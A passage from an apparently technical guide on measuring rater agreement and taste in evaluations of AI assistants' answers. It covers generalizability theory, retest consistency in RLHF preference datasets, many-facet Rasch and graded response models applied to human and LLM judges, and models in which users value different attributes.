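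Hönekopp pointed out that averages can be reliable even when individuals barely agree. If 80 judges' ratings have a correlation of only 0.10 with each other, Cronbach's alpha is still 0.90. But low correlations between individuals don't prove that tastes differ. If two judges' ratings have a correlation of 0.40, and one judge's ratings on two occasions also have a correlation of 0.40, then people agree with each other as well as they agree with themselves, and everything stable in their judgements would be shared.

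Every judge in Hönekopp's experiments therefore rated every face twice, a week apart, on a seven-point scale, in a new random order each time. In the first experiment, 31 people rated 77 faces. The second used 60 Asian, Black and white faces and an equally mixed group of 31 judges, to test whether more variety would increase the role of private taste. In the third, 100 students rated 54 faces. Differences between faces represent shared taste, and the judge-by-face interaction represents private taste, which we simply call "taste". The last column gives private taste as a share of the two together, which Hönekopp calls the beholder index.

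| Experiment | Faces (shared taste) | Judge by face (private taste) | Judges (severity) | Error | Beholder index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34.0% | 32.7% | 12.6% | 18.2% | 0.49 |
| Second, mixed faces and judges | 26.3% | 33.3% | 15.2% | 21.9% | 0.56 |
| Third | 32.9% | 25.8% | 18.5% | 19.2% | 0.44 |

Private and shared taste were about equally strong in all three experiments. An analyst with data from only one session could not have separated private taste from error, and might have dismissed half of the variation in the first experiment as noise, even though nearly two thirds of that half was stable.

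The index depends heavily on which faces the judges see. When Hönekopp reran the analysis with only the half of the faces with middling average ratings, the index rose to 0.84. With only the most and least attractive faces, it fell to 0.35. The variance from private taste hardly changed, at 0.64 for the middling faces and 0.68 for the extreme ones, but the variance from shared taste rose from 0.13 to 1.26. The wrong answer in our table has the same effect as the extreme faces. A claim that raters' tastes account for half of their stable judgements is therefore only meaningful for a particular mix of answers. The variance from private taste is a better figure than the index for comparing datasets that use the same scale.

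Severity is harder to interpret than it appears in the table, because someone who gives low marks may use the scale differently or may like the faces less. In the third experiment, Hönekopp timed how long judges looked at each face. People looked longer at attractive faces, and judges who gave higher marks overall tended to look longer too, though the correlations were small (0.23 to 0.31). So at least some of the difference in severity reflected real differences in liking. If severity counts as private taste, the index rises to between 0.57 and 0.65. The same doubt applies to ratings of assistants. Dev may mark strictly or may get less out of every answer than the others do, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

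Other researchers have used the same approach for different judgements. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rating how masculine or feminine unfamiliar faces looked had an average correlation of 0.79 with each other and 0.87 with their own earlier ratings, so nearly all of the stable judgement was shared. For dominance, the figures were 0.37 and 0.62, so private taste could account for much more of the judgement. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* applies Hönekopp's model to abstract art, where private taste is much stronger than for faces. Judgements of accuracy and length in assistants' answers differ in a similar way, but the percentages may not carry over.

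These comparisons treat a rater's agreement with themselves as an upper limit on agreement with others, which is usually reasonable but fails if the raters change in the same direction between sessions. For the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored how subjective some texts were and later rescored them, including texts on which they had first disagreed widely. Their second scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, more than either annotator's did with their own first scores. They may have come to understand the scale in the same way, in which case the change between rounds was learning rather than random inconsistency. Hönekopp's model includes separate terms for shifts between sessions, and for faces these were close to zero.

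### Choosing the number of raters, answers and repeats

Once a pilot study has produced estimates of the variances, a decision study uses them to predict how reliable other designs would be. When the same raters judge every answer, the error in an answer's relative position is

error = taste variance / raters + inconsistency variance / (raters × repeats)

Adding raters shrinks both the private taste and error terms, but having the same raters repeat their ratings shrinks only the error term. In Hönekopp's first experiment, the variances were 0.72 for faces, 0.69 for private taste and 0.39 for error. Suppose we can collect eight ratings per face.

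| Design | Reliability of the average rating | Reliability of one judge's private taste |
|---|---|---|
| 8 judges, once each | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 4 judges, twice each | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 2 judges, four times each | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The best design depends on what the score is for. A developer who wants the average opinion of an answer should ask as many people as possible once each. One who wants to adapt the assistant to particular users needs repeated ratings from each of them, and other people's ratings add nothing to the last column. A less obvious drawback of the eight-judge design is that its data could not have produced the 0.69 and 0.39 used in the table. A sensible compromise is to collect most ratings once and have each rater repeat a small share of them.

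The number of answers matters most when the aim is to compare assistants. Suppose we want an assistant's average score over all the questions users might ask, and every rating comes from a new person. The error variance is then

answer variance / answers + (rater variance + remainder) / total ratings

With the variances from the running example and a budget of 120 ratings, rating 120 answers once each gives an error variance of 0.035, or a standard error of 0.19 points. Rating 30 answers four times each gives a standard error of 0.32. Spreading the ratings over more answers reduces the error because the first term shrinks while the second stays the same. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar result by Dorner and Hardt for two-way comparisons: under certain assumptions, if the budget is large enough, it is better to label new items than to relabel old ones. This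 is good advice for ranking assistants, but a dataset with one rating per answer contains no information about disagreement.

The calculation is also too optimistic when the same people rate many answers, as they usually do. If Ana prefers short answers to every question, she will mark down a wordy assistant on all of them, and only adding raters, not questions, will cancel this out. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compares simulations that track raters across items with simulations that draw fresh ratings for each item. On DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, the best number of raters per item for one measure of error rose from 40 to 100 when the simulation tracked raters across items.

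Analysts must also decide whether the raters are a sample or the whole population of interest. If Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev represent millions of users, another four people might have different tastes, so taste counts as error in the average. If they are a four-person team buying an assistant for themselves, no other raters matter, and their average taste is part of what the score should measure. If each of them also gave the same ratings when asked again, the reliability of the average would be 1 instead of 0.89. Each figure is valid for its own purpose, but the higher one doesn't support claims about other users.

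LLM judges are easy to run repeatedly, but repeats mostly measure how consistent one setup is, not how much scores depend on the choice of model and the wording of the instructions. In Kishore's simulated example, five runs of the same model with the same instructions had an alpha between 0.91 and 0.94. A score from one run had a generalizability of only 0.74 once model and wording counted as sources of error. Averaging five runs raised this to 0.78, while averaging four runs spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88.

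Real models can do much worse. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) had 11 open models assess 189 interviews under many combinations of instructions and scoring methods. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between patients accounted for only 10.5%. One model with one set of instructions had a dependability of 0.11. Averaging over all 11 models, five wordings and three answer formats raised it to only 0.53. Much of the problem was severity, as some models rated almost everyone as more depressed than other models did.

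Trained raters don't necessarily do better. Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, analysed ratings of mathematics lessons by 63 certified raters who attended calibration meetings every two weeks. The generalizability of their ratings was 0.114 over all criteria. Because the ratings were used to measure the teacher, differences between one teacher's lessons counted as error, so not all of the unreliability came from the raters.

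Estimates from small pilots deserve caution. Kishore's simulation had only three LLM judges, and the 95% confidence interval for the variance in their severity ran from 0.02 to 4.14. Our figure of 0.22 comes from four users and three answers, so it is only an illustration.

### How consistent people are about assistants' answers

Few public datasets can be used to properly separate taste from inconsistency, because the same person rarely rates the same answer twice. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found accidental repeats in two datasets. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements. They argue that developers should check whether those judgements express preferences at all before working out how to combine them.

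In PRISM, one of the datasets, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with language models and rated the replies on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as 1 to 100 (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, in the follow-up study *PRISM-X*). Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of ratings that one person had given to replies to the same or a very similar prompt. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. Of the 683 pairs they found, 136 (20%) were inconsistent.

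That figure is a poor estimate of inconsistency as generalizability theory defines it. Nearly all of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies, so in the other 71 the person may have liked one reply better. The rate also depends on how the researchers select the pairs. In a robustness check with the same cut-off for similar prompts, they counted 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. Neither percentage measures how often someone changes their mind about the same reply.

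The researchers looked more closely at the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. The scores within each pair differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted these pairs into four types.

| Type | Meaning | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no real preference but answers anyway | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" received 10, 50 and 100 from one person |
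| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot, and different considerations come to mind each time | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the reply or misunderstood the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the prompt received 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater cares about the matter but has not reached a firm view | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement received 63 and 85 |

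The percentages in this table describe only ratings that changed, because the researchers picked these pairs for their inconsistency. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 57% of all ratings are meaningless. They acknowledge that the analysis gives no base rate. To get one, they would also need to count the identical replies that people rated consistently.

The types are less certain than the changes in score. To classify a pair, the researchers judged whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content. They report that all 18 inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, and take the strong link between content and type as support for their scheme. But they assigned the types partly by content, so a strong link is expected. Some of the changes in score also have a simpler explanation. People in PRISM rated up to four replies side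 by side, and a plain "Hi there!" may reasonably get a lower score next to three better greetings than next to three bad ones.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, is used to test sensitivity to wording. Its raters scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts that up to 100 people had rated. They considered three pairs equivalent in meaning. On those, a person's two ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8% of cases, by 16 to 30 in 12.5%, and by more than 30 in 16.7%. In the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be clearly more harmful, but 7.9% of people rated it more than 15 points lower than the other.

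In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to one request for help with disabling a nuclear reactor's safeguards and 0 to another. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the raters as a group didn't treat these two as equivalent, giving them averages of 79.6 and 64.7. They may have seen a real difference between a request that mentions "ignoring alarms" and a more technical one about "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". A pair about finding security flaws in software is better evidence of inconsistency. Its averages were almost the same, 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of people rated the two requests more than 30 points apart. Some rated the first higher and others the second, so the differences cancelled out in the average.

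Ghafouri and colleagues argue that careless raters don't explain these inconsistencies, because they persist among people who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently, and because they vary with wording and content in a way that random carelessness would not. This is a fair answer to the claim that a few bad raters are responsible, but it doesn't rule out brief lapses by otherwise careful people. For example, one person rated a correct answer about burying a geocache (a container hidden as part of a treasure-hunting game) at 89 and then at 15. The researchers call this a non-attitude, but a slip of the mouse could have produced the same ratings.

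They also consider the objection that a richer statistical model of noise could account for the problem, for instance with separate parameters for each annotator and item. They accept that such models exist, but argue that the four types need different remedies. A developer should drop or discount non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences on the spot, fix the task where it causes artifacts, and keep genuine preferences. They add that the inconsistency is asymmetrical. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

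The first reply is persuasive, because a developer can't use a better model of noise to decide whether to rewrite the question. The second is weaker. A model with a severity term for each rater could represent a group that is both more lenient and less consistent. The 13-point gap may also arise partly because people who give most prompts a score near 100 have little room to vary. Still, the gap shows that removing inconsistent raters can change the balance of opinion in the data, since in this case it would also remove many of the more permissive opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve the models trained on the data.

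A planned retest avoids most of these difficulties. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* ran a three-day retest that hid people's earlier choices from them. Overall, people chose the same side in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, that gap could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction. Because of the gap, the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" judgements.

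These rates understate people's consistency, because either of the two judgements may differ from the person's usual one. Suppose someone picks their usual side with probability p on each occasion. Ignoring ties, the two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². We would therefore see 68% agreement if p were 0.8, meaning that people picked their usual side four times out of five. By the same calculation, p is about 0.85 for strong preferences and about 0.71 for slight ones.

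Retest figures are also easy to misread beside figures for agreement between people. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), experts who sorted sentences into categories chose the same category on a second occasion 71% to 90% of the time, while the Fleiss' kappa between experts was 0.28. The first figure is raw agreement and the second is corrected for chance, so the real gap is smaller than it appears, and the comparison is weaker evidence of stable personal standards than it seems. A fair comparison would use the same coefficient for both.

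The same person can judge the same conversations inconsistently even within a single session. In *PRISM-X*, 530 of the original PRISM participants talked to four models at once, then rated each conversation and also ranked the models. Kirk and colleagues turned each person's ratings into a ranking, and its top model matched the top model in the person's own ranking in only 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Some of the mismatch probably comes from near-ties among the four models.

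People seem much steadier about what they want in general. Kirk and colleagues showed participants the short descriptions they had written two years earlier of how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that their description still reflected their preferences. Agreeing with an old statement is easier than writing it again, so the 92% figure probably overstates how stable their preferences are. Still, a user like Ana could truthfully say every year that short answers are best and sometimes rate a particular long one higher.

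## Item response models that correct for the rater

Variance components show how much severity varies across raters. An item response model estimates each rater's severity and corrects the scores for it. The model calculates the probability of each possible rating from unobserved properties of the answer, the criterion and the rater. Unlike an average, it doesn't treat the step from 1 to 2 on a rating scale as equal to the step from 6 to 7.

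Exam boards use such models because a candidate's mark shouldn't depend on which examiner reads the essay. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide for language testers, analyses essays that 18 trained raters marked on a four-level scale. For essays of equal quality, the harshest rater's marks averaged 1.23 points below the most lenient rater's. The two harshest raters agreed closely, so an agreement coefficient for that pair did not show that both marked well below the rest.

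### The many-facet Rasch model

John Linacre introduced the model in 1989, extending one that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch had devised for people answering test questions. A facet is anything that systematically affects a rating, in our case the answer, the criterion and the rater. For each step up the scale, from category k − 1 to category k, the model sets

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = answer quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold k

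The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives the higher of two neighbouring ratings. These odds are higher for better answers. A difficult criterion lowers the odds for every rater, and a severe rater lowers them for every answer. Each step of the scale has its own threshold because raters may move easily from 5 to 6 but hesitate to give a 7. All four terms are measured in logits, the unit of log odds.

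The simplest case is a yes-or-no criterion, which has only one step. Suppose the criterion's difficulty and threshold are both zero, and an answer has a quality of 1.0. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log odds of "yes" are 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5, so the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82. For a severe rater with a severity of +0.5, the log odds are 0.5 and the probability is 0.62. In the model, the whole gap comes from severity. The corrected score is the prediction for a rater of average severity (0), which is 0.73. On longer scales, testers call this prediction a fair average.

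This calculation has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, the only difference is that Bradley–Terry subtracts a rival's score from the first score, rather than a difficulty.

As in Bradley–Terry, the zero point is arbitrary, because adding 1 to every answer's quality and 1 to every rater's severity changes no prediction. The Council of Europe chapter fixes the zero point by setting the average severity and the average criterion difficulty to zero. A rater with a severity of 0.5 is therefore half a logit harsher than the average rater in that analysis.

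### Raters have to share answers

The severe rater says "yes" to the answer of quality 1.0 with probability 0.62, the same probability with which the lenient rater says "yes" to an answer of quality 0. If each rated only that answer, nobody could tell from the ratings which answer was better. The model can separate severity from quality only if raters have some answers in common, directly or through a chain of other raters. Psychometricians call this linkage.

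Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, suggest collecting three to five ratings per answer, but warn that this isn't enough by itself. If Ana and Ben rate all the answers from one assistant, and Cleo and Dev rate all the answers from another, the two assistants can't be compared even though every answer has two ratings.

Sparse links cause another problem when tastes differ. Suppose the short answer from the running example is the only one that both Ana and Cleo rated. Ana gave it a 6 and Cleo gave it a 4, so Cleo seems two points more severe. (The model works in logits, but points are easier to follow.) If they shared only the long answer, Cleo would seem two points more lenient. The mistake spreads to everything else Cleo rated. In the first case, the correction would treat Cleo's 2 for the wrong answer as equivalent to a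 4 from Ana, although Ana also gave that answer a 2 in the running example. A few shared answers are enough to estimate the model, but they need to be varied enough for differences in taste to cancel out.

### Raters who keep to the middle, and raters who don't fit

Some raters avoid the ends of the scale, a habit called centrality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure it by giving each rater their own thresholds and calculating how far apart these are. Suppose a rater of average severity rates an answer of quality 0 on a three-point scale. If the rater's thresholds are −3 and +3, the middle rating is exp(3) ≈ 20 times as likely as either end, so its probability is 20/(1 + 20 + 1) ≈ 0.91. With thresholds of −0.5 and +0.5, it is only 0.45. Widely spaced thresholds therefore indicate centrality, and the paper's index correctly treats them that way, though one sentence in its explanation reverses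 the relationship.

Fit statistics measure how far a rater's ratings depart from the model's predictions. The analyst takes the difference between each observed and expected rating, divides it by the model's predicted standard deviation, and squares the result. For the lenient rater above, a "yes" gives 0.22 and a "no" gives 4.48. Since "yes" has a probability of 0.82, the expected average is 0.82 × 0.22 + 0.18 × 4.48 ≈ 1. Outfit is the plain average of these values over a rater's judgements, and a few very surprising ratings can raise it sharply. Infit is a weighted average that is less sensitive to such ratings.

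A common rule of thumb accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5. Higher values indicate ratings that are erratic, or at least don't follow the common pattern. Lower values indicate ratings that vary less than expected, which can happen when a rater stays near the middle of the scale.

### The demand for invariance

Measurement invariance holds when a criterion means the same thing to different groups of raters. Rasch's followers require a strong form of it, in which comparing two answers gives the same result whoever the rater is. The lenient rater's odds of saying "yes" are 4.48 for the answer of quality 1.0 and 1.65 for the answer of quality 0. The severe rater's odds are 1.65 and 0.61. The ratio between the two odds is 2.72 for both raters because severity cancels out.

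If every rater has rated every answer, the model gives any two answers whose ratings have the same total the same estimated quality, however the individual ratings are distributed.

These properties hold only if the ratings fit the model. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters* that the Rasch tradition requires the data to fit the model. When they don't, the analyst looks for a fault in the criteria, the raters or the definition of the construct instead of adding terms to the model to improve the fit.

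Other psychometricians prefer a model that describes the ratings they have. One common choice is the graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969:

P(rating of k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (quality − threshold k)))

Discrimination measures how sharply the ratings separate good answers from bad ones, and it can vary between criteria or raters. With a threshold of zero and a discrimination of 2, the probability of reaching category k rises from 0.12 for an answer of quality −1 to 0.88 for one of quality 1. With a discrimination of 0.5, it rises only from 0.38 to 0.62. The model therefore gives more weight to ratings with high discrimination when it estimates quality.

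This flexibility makes the size of a difference in quality depend on the criterion. A one-unit difference now changes the log odds by 2 under one criterion and 0.5 under another. Stanford AIMS Lab presents both sides of the dispute. Equal discrimination gives the scale a common unit, but throwing out criteria to achieve it wastes information about which ones work well. Giving more weight to higher discrimination is also risky for ratings of assistants. If discrimination varies by rater and most raters like short answers, those who like long ones will seem to discriminate poorly, and their ratings will count for less.

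### Fifteen raters and nineteen summarisers

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the many-facet model to ratings that OpenAI had collected to compare 19 sources of news summaries. Most of the sources were language models, but others included human writers and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage of the article, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality.

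For the 371 summaries with at least two raters, weighted kappa was 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. The low values partly reflect how often raters gave a 7, especially for accuracy and coherence. Raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time. The model still showed clear differences between raters. Three were consistently lenient, three were mostly severe, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

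The correction changed the ranking. T5 had the highest average rating of the language models, followed by a model trained on news summaries and a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback. After the correction, the 6.7-billion-parameter model and a smaller one trained the same way ranked above every other model and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages misrepresented the models because some had lenient raters and others had harsh ones.

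The ranking is hard to trust because it compares average qualities from separate models, one fitted for each summariser. Each model has its own zero, and the paper reports no common anchor to align them. Suppose two summarisers both have a true quality of 1.0, but the first has only raters with a severity of −0.5 and the second only raters with a severity of +0.5. If each fit sets its own raters' average severity to zero, the estimated qualities are 1.5 and 0.5, and the gap between them comes entirely from the difference in severity that the correction should remove.

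This problem mostly disappears if the same raters judge all the summarisers equally often. But then severity can't have distorted the raw averages much either, because each average includes the same harsh and lenient raters. The paper reports that most raters scored all 19 summaries of every article they judged, which is hard to reconcile with its explanation of the new ranking. Some imbalance is possible, because 6,312 ratings of 639 articles is only about ten per article, too few to cover all 19 summaries each time. Part of the change also can't come from correcting for raters, because the larger human-feedback model had already moved up to second place in an item response model with no rater terms.

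Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried adding the summariser as another facet but couldn't estimate that model, probably because each summary comes from only one summariser. Adding 1 to a summariser's effect and subtracting 1 from the quality of all its summaries would change no prediction. A simpler solution is to fit one model to all the summaries, with a single severity for each rater, and then average the estimated qualities by summariser. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept, and their evidence that raters differ is more convincing than their new ranking of the summarisers.

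### Nine language models as raters of hate speech

Sachdeva and Boudol compared nine language models with 11,143 people who had rated social media comments on ten criteria, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. They anchored the scale by holding the comments' scores and the criteria's difficulties at the values estimated from the human ratings, then estimated each model's severity on that scale. All nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median person did.

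They also built a second scale from the language models' ratings alone. It ranked 5,990 comments in much the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916, though the wide range of comments probably raised that figure. The scales diverged at the upper end, where the models needed much stronger evidence than the human raters did to label a comment dehumanising, violent or genocidal.

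On a working scale, each threshold should be higher than the one before, so that "strongly agree" takes more than "agree". The thresholds for the criteria on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were in no consistent order, a problem that the correlation did not show. Yet the nine models agreed well about violence, with an alpha of 0.758 on a set of 70 comments.

These findings are compatible, because disordered thresholds usually mean that raters skip an option. Suppose a three-point scale has thresholds of +1 and −1. At quality 0, the middle option has a probability of 0.16 and each end has 0.42, and the middle is never the most likely choice at any quality. Raters who all jump from "strongly disagree" to "agree" at the same point will have a high alpha, even though they skip the options in between. The analyst can then merge options. The dataset's makers had already reduced the violence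 criterion to two options because of how people used it, so language models aren't the only raters with this difficulty. Sachdeva and Boudol used the merged options when they calculated the 0.916.

### Consistency and difficulty in LLM judges

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) used the graded response model to test seven LLM judges. Each judge scored the same material with four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. The model estimated a single quality for each answer across all four versions, but estimated discrimination and thresholds separately for each version.

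The researchers calculated two figures for each judge and criterion. The first measures how much the spread of estimated quality among answers with the same score varies between versions of the instructions. They accepted up to 10% variation. The second is marginal reliability, the share of variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error, which should be at least 0.70.

No judge passed on every criterion. On answers from HelpSteer2, only Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o met both standards for helpfulness, and no judge had a reliability above 0.68 for coherence. When judging images, all seven were reliable (0.80 to 0.96) but very sensitive to wording, with variations of 16% to 132%. More detailed instructions often helped. When GPT-4o rated how natural a reply sounded, they reduced its variation from 28% to 10%, and to 1% when it also had to reason step by step. But step-by-step reasoning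 raised GPT-4o-mini's variation from 21% to 47%.

These are tests of repeatability, so they can't detect a bias that all four versions share.

Choi and colleagues then compared the judges with people. On text, the quality estimated from the judges' scores generally rose with the human scores, though on a different scale. On images, it sometimes levelled off or fell as the human scores rose, which suggests that the judges were responding to something other than what people meant by quality. The researchers' measure of overall distance from human judgement has the same anchoring problem as the summary rankings, because each analysis assumes that quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A judge that scores every answer one point lower than people do would have different thresholds but much the same distribution of estimated quality. The distance is therefore a poor test of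 whether a judge is too strict, although the researchers suggest using it that way.

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) studied what remains after correcting for the rater. They fitted many-facet models separately to the ratings that eight people and 17 small LLM judges gave 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. For each summary on each criterion, they calculated the average gap between observed and expected ratings. They call this "residual hardness" and use it as a sign of how difficult the summary was to judge.

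The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but their estimates of residual hardness correlated at only 0.09 to 0.15, depending on the type of correlation. Keeping only the three human experts and the seven largest judges raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69 and left the one for hardness at 0.09. Fitting one model to all the raters made little difference. The judges had most trouble with consistency, meaning whether a summary's facts match the article. On that criterion, hardness was above the group's median in 74.7% of cases for the judges and 50.8% for people. For coherence, it was above the median in 34.8% of cases for the judges and 57.3% for people.

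The name "hardness" is partly misleading, because the model gives each summary a single quality for all four criteria. If every rater gives a summary 5 for consistency and 2 for coherence, the model may expect about 3.5 for both, leaving large gaps between expected and actual ratings even though the raters agree completely. Cong and colleagues found that the rank correlations between hardness and rater agreement were between −0.83 and −0.87 for people, but only between −0.37 and −0.62 for the judges. More of the judges' hardness therefore seems to come from something other than disagreement. The study does establish that two groups can rank summaries similarly and still differ in where their ratings depart from the model. Any differences in taste would also be part of those departures.

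### Why severity can't explain Ana and Cleo

In the running example, Ben's average rating is one point above the overall mean and Dev's is one point below it. A severity correction subtracts one point from Ben's ratings and adds one to Dev's, which gives the corrected table.

| User | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 2 |
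| Cleo | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Dev | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Ana and Ben now agree perfectly, and so do Cleo and Dev, because the raters in each pair differed only in severity. Severity can't explain why Ana and Cleo prefer different answers, since they have the same average and so the same severity.

The full model has the same limit. The short and long answers each have a total of 20, so they get the same estimated quality. The model predicts that each user will rate the two correct answers alike, and treats the actual two-point gaps as chance. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, from the maker of the program Facets, describes raters in the model as independent experts, not "scoring machines". But the model lets these experts differ only in how severe they are and, in some versions, how they use the scale, not in which answer they think is better.

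Fit statistics don't reliably show the split. Ana and Cleo have the same expected ratings and depart from them by the same amounts, so their infit and outfit are identical. If 19 users shared Ana's taste and only Cleo preferred long answers, Cleo's ratings would fit badly, and an analyst might mistake Cleo for a careless rater. Many quality-control procedures would retrain such a rater or drop their ratings, which would improve the fit by removing the only evidence of a minority preference.

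### Testing whether severity depends on the answer

Psychometricians have a more direct test. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) lists five effects that the method can detect. Besides severity, centrality, randomness and halo effects, in which a general impression colours every criterion, there is differential severity, meaning that a rater is harsher on some kinds of work than on others. To test for it, the analyst adds a term to the model:

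log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = answer quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold k − adjustment for this rater and this type of answer

If the adjustment is zero, the rater is equally severe on both types. Suppose Ana rates many short and long answers, and the estimated severity is −0.8 logits for the short ones and +0.8 for the long ones, each with a standard error of 0.3. The difference of 1.6 is almost four times its standard error of √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Cleo would show the opposite pattern. The three answers in our table are too few for such a test, because with one rating of each type the adjustment could reflect a momentary whim.

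Sachdeva and Boudol ran three tests of this sort on their language models. In the first, they looked for criteria on which a model was unusually severe, and 30 of 90 adjustments were statistically significant. All nine models readily applied the general label "hate speech" but were mostly slow to call a comment dehumanising or genocidal. For one comment about violence against disabled people, 75% of human raters identified a call for mass killing, but only 11% of the models did. In the second test, they reversed the order of the questions. This made four models significantly less likely to give higher ratings, and cut the odds of a higher rating by 46% for GPT-OSS 120B. The third test compared comments about different groups of people. Of 126 adjustments, 82 were significant, far more than chance would produce. All nine models were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than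 their general severity predicted.

Because the human ratings fixed the comments' scores, these adjustments measure how the models' ratings differ from people's. They don't show whether the models or the people were closer to a correct standard.

The choice of reference matters even more when raters differ in taste. Suppose three users like short answers and a fourth likes long ones. Each rates the type they prefer one point higher than a neutral user would, and the other type one point lower. The average user then rates short answers half a point higher than a neutral user would, and long ones half a point lower. Relative to that average, the first three users each have an adjustment of half a point, while the fourth has one of a point and a half. The fourth user's preference looks three times as strong as the others', although all four preferences are equally strong. An analyst who flags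 the largest adjustments will therefore mostly flag people with unpopular preferences.

The analyst also has to decide which features to test. A test for length would detect the split between Ana and Cleo, but a test for the question's topic would miss it if each rater's preferred length were the same on every topic. When nobody knows in advance what divides the raters, the analyst can instead use a model that estimates several directions of preference from the ratings.

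Finally, whether to correct for a significant adjustment depends on what the ratings are for. An exam board would treat Ana's result as bias, because candidates shouldn't lose marks for an examiner's dislike of long essays. But if Ana is rating answers for personal use, the adjustment measures what Ana wants, and correcting for it would make the score less useful to Ana.

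## Models in which users value different things

If nobody knows in advance what divides the raters, the analyst needs a model in which users can value different things. The many-facet Rasch model gives each answer one quality for everybody. A model of this other kind gives each answer a separate utility for each user, which is a number for how much that user values the answer.

If utilities could vary freely, the analyst could predict nothing from them, because a user's view of one answer would have no bearing on their view of the next. The analyst therefore has to assume some pattern. Users might weigh the same attributes differently, want different amounts of one attribute, or belong to groups that each rank answers in their own way.

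### Different weights on the same attributes

In a multidimensional model, a user's utility for an answer is a weighted sum:

utility = weight 1 × attribute 1 + weight 2 × attribute 2 + …

The attributes belong to the answer and the weights belong to the user.

The running example fits this model exactly if length is −1 for the short answer, +1 for the long one and 0 for the wrong one. Each rating then equals the user's average, plus 1 for a correct answer or minus 2 for a wrong one, plus the user's weight times the length. A severity model leaves out this last term. Ana and Ben have a weight of −1, while Cleo and Dev have a weight of +1. Cleo's rating of the long answer, for example, is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

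A perfect fit to twelve ratings proves little, and it doesn't show that these users care about length. Any other attribute that separates the two correct answers, such as warmth, would fit equally well. Distinguishing length from warmth would require ratings of answers in which the two vary independently, including some long, cold answers and some short, warm ones.

Analysts can measure attributes directly, for example by counting words, or estimate them from patterns in the ratings. Estimated attributes are ambiguous because different attributes can produce the same utilities. A weight of 3 on accuracy and 1 on length gives the same utilities as a weight of 2 on "accuracy plus length" and 1 on "accuracy minus length". Analysts can't tell from ratings alone which pair users respond to, so they have to add a constraint, such as assuming that each rater responds to only one attribute.

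A weighted sum also fails when users want a moderate amount of something. If the weight on length is positive, utility keeps rising as the answer grows, so the model predicts that Cleo would prefer a ten-page answer to any shorter one.

### Different ideal amounts

The psychologist Clyde Coombs published a model in 1950 that avoids this problem. In an ideal-point model, utility falls with distance from the amount a user wants:

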